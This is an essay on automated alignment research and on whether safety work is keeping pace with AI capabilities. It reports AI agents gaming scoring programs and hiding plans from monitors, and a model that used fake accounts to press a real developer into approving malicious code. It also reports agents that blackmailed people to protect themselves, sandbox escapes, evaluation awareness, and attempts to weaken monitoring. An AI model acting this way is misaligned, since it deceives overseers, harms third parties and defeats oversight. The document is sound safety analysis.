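Some people building automated researchers also want restraint. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up the company's research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

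### OpenAI's 2023 plan

OpenAI officially adopted this approach in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, set up a "superalignment" team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use a vast amount of computing power to have it work on aligning more capable systems. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

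In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the training of the much more capable GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at around the level of GPT-3.5, much better than the weaker model but worse than it could do with correct supervision. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year into the team's planned four, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. He then joined Anthropic.

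The team ended before anyone could properly test the idea, and the models of 2024 were not good enough at research to test it with. The episode does suggest that a company may be slow to give safety research the resources it has publicly promised.

OpenAI now has a similar plan with a different date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and says such a system could also be an alignment researcher. The company says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, and that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

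### How much AI research AI can do

In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months.

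In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed without intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices by people. The rate also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

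OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

METR estimated that over the past year Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined measure of benchmark scores (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the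 evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the central idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

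*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* covers two similar case studies. In each, agents received the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded their answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

These are small tests, and the models have been improving quickly. For now, though, AI is much better at improving a score than at deciding what is worth investigating. Alignment research involves both, and agents have so far done well only in experiments where they had a score to improve.

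### AI agents as alignment researchers

The first of two Anthropic experiments took up the question from OpenAI's 2023 study, with Leike as one of the authors. People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. To imitate this, a small model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The aim is to get the larger model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

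score = (larger model's result − small model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − small model's result)

For example, if the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the larger model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that gets the larger model to 70 percent scores 0.5.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

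The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another promising method worked only on mathematics. The researchers tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set it up badly, though they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents started with.

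The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. In the programming task, some ran the code to see whether it worked, when they were supposed to be finding out how to learn from an unreliable teacher.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, training for about 30 minutes on one processor per attempt. The researchers also scored the results on a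 test the agents never saw, to guard against overfitting. The best methods beat the untrained model on that test for all ten faults, and still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The comparison is biased in the agents' favor, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each attempt, while the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

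The researchers also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In the April experiment, agents had done much better when each began with a different broad direction, because otherwise many of them tried the same few approaches. People may still be useful for getting agents to explore a wider range of approaches, even if their specific ideas add little on problems like these.

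In another test, closer to the loop itself, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives a model before release. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus, which had Anthropic's full training.

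This is encouraging, since a weaker model did most of the work of making a stronger one behave well on the audit. But the stronger model scored only 158 on a capability index, against the weaker model's 156. People had also built the audit and knew which ten faults to look for. A model aligning a much more capable successor might have neither advantage.

### Checking the work

A machine can check a proof or run a program's tests, but much of alignment research is about how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers could be dangerous in such research, because flawed human judgement lets their mistakes through. Chen's team chose faults with existing tests partly to avoid this problem. They warn that some faults have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker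 models for anyone to write one.

One reply is that checking an idea is usually easier than having it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They also hope that a general solution to learning from a weak teacher would help people train AI on problems that have no clear score. They think designing good measurements is replacing having and testing ideas as the main difficulty.

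That still leaves people with the part that is hardest to check. Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest training agents to explain their work clearly.

Good measurements can also miss damage. In the August experiment, a method counted only if it didn't clearly reduce the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed this check, yet all ten models got worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check used too few examples to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. Missing such a drop matters little in a small research model, but a similar gap in the tests for a powerful model could hide something dangerous.

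### Keeping up with capability research

The same agents can also work on making models more capable. They may well help more there, because capability research has more tasks with a quick, clear score.

Suppose AI makes well-defined work ten times faster and doesn't speed up anything else. If 80 percent of capability research is well defined, that research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6. If only half of safety research is well defined, it speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Safety research would move faster than before but still fall further behind capability research.

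Chen and colleagues have a similar worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour of training to test. But some faults may appear only when a model has been working for days, and researchers may need many such runs to detect them reliably. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, though perhaps more slowly than capability.

Companies could compensate by giving safety research a larger share of their agents and computing power. At $4 an hour, agents are cheap enough to make this realistic. It would help most with work that many agents can do at once, and least with work that has to wait for a long experiment or a human decision. Companies would also have to keep their commitments, and OpenAI's superalignment team had trouble getting the resources it was promised. None of the figures from OpenAI or METR shows whether safety research is moving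 faster or slower than capability research.

### A helper that does subtly bad work

A misaligned model doing alignment research would be in a good position to cause harm. It could write a test that misses a particular fault, or neglect research that would expose that fault. Even without a plan of its own, it might produce answers that score well instead of correct ones.

In the August experiment, AI monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating consisted of rerunning the same method to try to get a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The monitors may share the agents' blind spots, because Claude Opus 4.8 was reviewing the work of other copies of itself. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

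People don't have to trust the helper completely. They can have different models check one another, plant known errors to see whether the checkers report them, and repeat important experiments themselves. These checks should work well against a careless helper, but they may fail against one that is deliberately deceptive and more capable than its checkers, because it might recognise the planted errors and report only those.

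Using more agents may add to the difficulty. Anthropic reports that, in another 2026 study, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Both experiments in automated alignment research used teams.

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thinks that automated safety research is the main hope of the AI companies that consider these difficulties at all, and that it could fail for several reasons. Once AI does the research, a year might bring many years' worth of progress and very different kinds of AI, so evidence about current models might be a poor guide. People might also be unable to understand what vastly superhuman systems are doing, even after a long investigation. He has put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent.

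### When the loop could replace a prior solution

The loop can start only if some model is capable enough to do difficult alignment research while people can still check its work and correct the model if it goes wrong. If such research requires a model that could already escape correction, developers would have to align that model without its help, and Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try would apply to it.

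The evidence from 2026 is encouraging but incomplete. Models that people can still correct are already good at reducing faults that people know how to measure. They are not yet good at open-ended research, which probably includes much of the hardest alignment work, and nobody knows how much more dangerous they will be by the time they become good at it.

After that, developers need evidence for each new generation beyond the output of the model that produced the methods, and they have to be able to wait when they don't have it. If they can do this each time, they don't need a finished solution to alignment before AGI, but they do need the first automated researcher to be trustworthy enough to start with.

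## How far safety work lags behind capabilities

Whether the first automated researchers will be trustworthy enough depends largely on how fast alignment methods are improving. Pessimists expect that, at current rates of progress, developers will be able to build transformative systems, such as AI that automates AI research, before they have methods that stop those systems from going rogue and good evidence that the methods work.

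The claim that safety work lags behind capabilities is about whether AGI will be built before alignment is solved. Alignment methods could improve every year and still be too late, but even a tiny budget could be enough if the problem turned out to be easy.

### Warnings from 2022 and 2023

Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post of April 2022 is the bleakest well-known statement of this view. He treated it as obvious that humanity would not solve alignment in time, or even try very hard. He suggested that people measure "dignity" by how much they improve humanity's log odds of survival, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of surviving. On this scale, raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 percent, so work could still be worth doing when the odds looked hopeless. He has not become more hopeful about the research since.

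Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's superalignment team, gave a less fatalistic version in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI, a company of roughly 400 people, had about seven on its team for aligning superhuman systems. He was also unimpressed by much of the research, because some of it was theory with little connection to real models and some relied on human supervision, which he expected to fail once models did things people couldn't follow.

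He thought the companies' plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next came closest to being plausible, but was embarrassing to depend on. Even if it went fairly well, he expected that developers would not know whether their system was safe and would have to gamble on it or hold it back.

Still, he called the problem solvable. He argued that the effort spent on alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. He expected society to respond late and messily, as it did to covid in early 2020, and to put far more talent into the problem. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay on the path to superintelligence, he again called alignment solvable but warned that things could easily go wrong during a rapid burst of AI-driven progress.

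If Aschenbrenner was right, more people and money should help a great deal. Yudkowsky doubts that they would help enough in the time available.

### People, money and computing power

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. By his estimates, the technical field doubled in three years, growing about 26 percent a year.

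There is no equally careful count of capability researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, though many of them are not researchers. If Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100,000 machine-learning researchers were still right, there would be roughly 170 of them for every technical safety researcher. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, since most of the 100,000 don't work on frontier models, but the correction would have to be very large to make the two groups close in size.

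Publications show a similar imbalance. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 2 percent of all AI research.

Outside funding for safety research is small by industry standards. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest private funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. That July the British government and its partners announced £15 million for a grant programme called the Alignment Project. $40 million would buy about 1,300 AI processors at roughly $30,000 each, and OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra. Companies probably spend more on safety than outside funders do, but they rarely publish how much they spend or what share of their computing power goes to it. The best-known figure is still the 20 percent that OpenAI promised its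 superalignment team in 2023.

The small headcount doesn't prove that the field is too small, because once a few people have found a training method that works, a company can apply it to every model it makes. Headcounts also leave out the growing contribution of AI tools. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of alignment research at Anthropic were willing to give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants, according to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The behavior of the models is a better measure of whether safety work is keeping up.

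### How behaviour improved

Leike's January 2026 essay gives the best case for optimism. Early in 2025 he was nervous because companies were using much more reinforcement learning, which trains models on scored attempts at tasks, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 deceived people or lied at high rates. Leike wrote an internal memo about his fears, which he now says "didn't age well".

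Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit. One AI puts the model in a difficult scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A second AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.5. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of failure, in which agents blackmail people or do other harm to protect themselves or their goals.

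So the expected conflict between more reinforcement learning and good behaviour didn't appear, or at least Anthropic could manage it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger likewise thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, and says it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of an average person.

Protection against misuse improved too. British government testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

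The trend was less consistent in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 beat its predecessor on most measures of alignment. But Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model, was slightly less well aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview, by Anthropic's assessment. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Researchers who examined the network's internal activity found that it represented those actions as transgressions while carrying them out.

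### Mythos 5 and the real developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and had turned off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

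In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less often.

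Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had configured it wrongly. One incident happened in January 2026 but was found only after August, because the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch. Taking more than half a year to notice a break-in by its own model is a slow way for a company to learn from its mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

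### Faster capabilities and fewer escapes

Capabilities kept improving quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better at tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searching for security flaws. The same underlying model produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first such proof, published in September, had taken a team of agents 11 days.

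Behaviour seemed to improve even faster. To test whether its models respect limits, Anthropic puts them in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

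A reduction of more than 90 percent in five months is a big improvement if it reflects how the models behave elsewhere, but it doesn't cover every kind of good behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports a test of agents without their usual extra safeguards, in which the same model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

### Models that suspect a test

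Over the same period, models became more likely to notice that they might be in a test. When AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered this possibility in 96 percent of runs.

Models don't always write such suspicions down, so Anthropic also looks for them inside the network. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and an AI judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to something it chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results, which appear here beside those from the sandbox test.

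| Model | Went outside the weakened sandbox | Suspicion of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

A model that behaves well only when it classifies a task as a possible test would get good test results and still be dangerous. For example, a hypothetical model might break the rules in 1 percent of the tasks it classifies as possible tests and 30 percent of the rest. If it classifies 96 percent of test runs as possible tests, it breaks the rules in 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 30%, or about 2 percent, of test runs. If it classifies only 10 percent of its real work that way, it breaks the rules in 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 30%, or about 27 percent, of its real work. A model that breaks the rules 2 percent of the time everywhere would get the same test result.

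A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and believing it doesn't always improve the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had convinced itself they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

Researchers can try to measure how much of a model's good behaviour comes from suspecting that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The model became less suspicious and behaved better. If suspicion had been the main reason for its good behaviour, it should have behaved worse. Leike concluded that suspicion explained only a small part of the year's improvement, at least in Anthropic's models.

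That is good evidence about Opus 4.5, but Mythos 5.2 is a later and much more capable model. cheema complains that Anthropic has published almost nothing on whether suspicion makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether the models after Mythos 5 behaved better in recreations of the July incident because they were better trained or because they were better at spotting the test.

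Tests can also miss failures in models that don't recognize they are being tested. Developers find failures in tests, change the training and test again. If they do this often enough, the failures their tests can detect will become rare, and most of the remaining failures will be ones the tests miss.

### Systems that are harder to monitor

If tests before release can't show whether a model is safe, developers can monitor it in use. Usually they have one AI agent monitor another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable.

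In May 2026 AISI warned, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, that this kind of oversight would probably weaken unless people acted to preserve it. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Models have had to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't see this kind of thinking. Planning an attack is different from solving a mathematics problem,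 though, so the 40-minute figure doesn't show how long a plan Astra could hide.

Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, but had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

In a third experiment, the researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all its runs, so if it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

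This result is compatible with the 3.1 percent in Anthropic's test because Anthropic measured how often the model went outside its limits unprompted, while AISI measured how well it could escape when asked. Mythos 5.2 seems less inclined to break out than Mythos 5 but better at doing so unnoticed. That ability matters little for now if the model's inclinations are good, but if they are worse than they appear in tests, people are less likely to find out.

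Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for Astra. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own records and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work, but they reasoned about this openly, and METR found no sign that any of them had successfully falsified their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

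### Rarer failures, higher stakes

A better-aligned model can create more risk, because people give it more power and more to do. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin" and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's safety report. It misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did.

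The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. If agents do 1,000 unsupervised tasks a day and break the rules on 39 percent of them, they break the rules 390 times a day. If their successors break the rules on only 3.1 percent of tasks but do 20,000 a day, they break the rules 620 times a day, and each failure may be more serious.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, says he thinks models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In October, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the ways people manage risk. Some risks now appear during a model's development, before developers run their pre-release tests.

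Anthropic has become somewhat less confident too. In August it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", a change that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes to the incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. The reasons include its experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and the results of its alignment tests. The limitations include that models may suspect tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they get larger.

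Although he is one of Anthropic's more persistent critics, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the company's newest model. But he complained that such ratings still come down to "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement without saying what result would have changed it.

This leaves two reasonable readings of 2026. Optimists can say that each serious failure so far has led to better training and that the next models behaved better. Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that careful work solves most of today's problems, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. Pessimists can add that the improvement is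 easiest to show in the tests that models are learning to recognise.

The evidence supports the optimists about current models but is much less informative about the models that worry the pessimists. Rule-breaking fell twelvefold soon after the failures of Mythos 5, which supports the optimists' view. But models have also become harder to monitor, and the optimists' approach depends on people noticing what goes wrong.

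### What researchers expect

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers. Most doubted that the research then under way would solve alignment before AGI arrived. Alignment researchers know the work best, but their answers can't settle the question, because they chose the field partly out of worry and responded before the improvements that Leike describes.

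AI researchers in general were more divided. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. About a third said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, and slightly more said faster progress would. But around 70 percent wanted society to prioritise safety research more than it did.

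So a researcher can want more safety work without wanting a slowdown, which makes sense if they think safety research mainly lacks people and money. The respondents also expected to have a lot of time. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Some of them may prefer a different pace after seeing the models of 2026.

Forecasting markets and websites are not much help in judging whether alignment will be solved before AGI, because there is no agreed test for when alignment is solved or when AGI has arrived.

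### How much research is left?

To say whether alignment will be late, someone would have to know how much work remains. Suppose the technical safety field had N = 600 researchers in September 2025 and keeps growing at a continuous rate of g = 0.23, which is about 26 percent a year. After T years it will have put in

W = (N ÷ g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

researcher-years of work. By March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, T is about 2.5 and W is about 2,000. If AI tools made each person five times as productive throughout, the total would be equivalent to about 10,000.

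Nobody knows whether alignment needs 500 researcher-years of work or 50,000. Expert estimates of the time required have ranged from four years, in OpenAI's 2023 plan, to thirty or more, from Yudkowsky.

Estimates of how far safety work lags behind capabilities differ partly because people disagree about what has to be solved. Leike thinks people only have to align the first automated alignment researcher, whose work they should still be able to follow. That could leave a fairly small share of the work for people to do. If Yudkowsky is right that methods developed on weaker systems will break on dangerously powerful ones, most of the work may be on problems researchers haven't encountered yet.

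How quickly researchers have fixed some alignment failures is a poor guide to how long the others will take. Anthropic almost eliminated blackmail by its agents in tests within months, once it could measure the problem and knew what training data to add. But it also spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision of difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and by Leike's account it made little progress and wasn't sure why. Judging whether a superhuman system's plan is safe would be one of those tasks.

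Even a reliable figure for W would give a completion date only if the work could be divided freely among the available researchers, human or AI. Ten thousand researcher-years of work would take 10,000 researchers one year if their projects were independent, and much longer if each result depended on the one before.

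## What kinds of research need time

Delaying AGI by a year would give safety researchers another year of calendar time and another year of labor. If the delay came from not training stronger models, it would also keep researchers from studying those models. A project can have enough calendar time but too few researchers, or too few models worth studying, though people who argue about slowdowns tend to call all of this "more time".

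A shortage of people is a weak reason for delay. If the technical safety field has kept growing at its earlier rate, it has about 800 researchers in December 2026, and an extra year would give it roughly 900 researcher-years of work. Doubling the staff for a year would add about as much work without a delay, if the field could find enough trained people, and AI agents may make extra labor even easier to get. Delay is most useful for work that more people can't speed up. It may even harm work that has stalled because researchers don't yet have the right kind of system to study.

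### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks alignment involves a lot of work that adding researchers can't speed up. In *a note about differential technological development*, he distinguishes parallel research, which many people can do at once, from serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before. He explains the difference with a toy model.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 make up four projects that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. Even if the four projects run at the same time, the whole job takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. If something causes AGI to arrive two years sooner, they will be a year short, even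 if they have completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

The long projects stand for changes in a field's basic concepts. Soares thinks technical fields often develop around ideas that are slightly wrong. A new generation then learns enough of the existing techniques to understand the problem, and is young enough to find a different way of thinking about it, and the cycle repeats. He sees this pattern in the history of quantum physics and mathematical analysis. If alignment needs three such cycles, he doubts that any amount of talent could fit them into five years, and he considers even the 25 years in his toy model optimistic. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* similarly says that this sort of deep conceptual work has usually taken one person decades.

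This is why Soares rejects a common defence of research that advances both alignment and capability, which is that it advances alignment more. Suppose a project completes 200 person-years of the parallel work and brings AGI two years closer. In the toy model, this turns success into failure, even though it might look like two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability. The long projects take the most time to finish, and the 200 person-years didn't speed them up, so they are no longer done before AGI arrives.

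A reader of Soares's post asked whether the same reasoning applies to building AGI. If AGI also depends on a long chain of discoveries, a project that adds only parallel capability work doesn't bring it closer, and the trade might be fine. The reader guessed that Soares expects little serial work to remain before AGI. If so, the speed of progress in 2026 suggests Soares is right.

It is harder to say whether alignment really includes sequences of dependent research steps that take 25 years. Another reader pointed out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, and that engineering goes much faster when a country assigns many people to it in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-defined engineering problem, but that many engineers can help with the rest once somebody works out how to do it at all.

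The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares serial work to constructing a skyscraper, where builders must finish the frame of one storey before starting the next. He gives the need for serial work as a reason to start early, but is less sure of it than of his other reasons. The examples he knew from business research suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

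### Ten times the staff

Suppose a research programme would take its present staff 20 years, and a funder offers to multiply the staff by ten. Let s be the share of the work that is serial. The programme then takes

T = 20 × (s + (1 − s) ÷ 10) years.

T is still 20 years if all the work is serial, but it falls to 11 years if half is serial and to 3.8 years if only a tenth is.

If AGI is five years away, the programme with little serial work finishes in time, so it needs money but no slowdown. The half-serial programme needs six years beyond that, and further hiring can't make it finish in time, since even an infinite staff would take ten years. The fully serial programme needs fifteen years beyond that, and the new staff don't speed it up at all. Two people could therefore agree on how much alignment work remains and still disagree about whether a slowdown is needed, because they assume different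 values of s.

Nobody has measured s for alignment. The agents that did well in Anthropic's 2026 experiments worked on problems that split easily into hundreds of short attempts, so we can learn little from their success about the parts of alignment research that don't split this way.

### Time for ideas to spread

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes also thinks some work takes calendar time, no matter how many people do it. He includes more than research in this, because everyone with a large enough computer has to understand the principles of safe AI and apply them. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance, during which people refined the arguments, gathered evidence and wrote better textbooks, and some of the opponents died.

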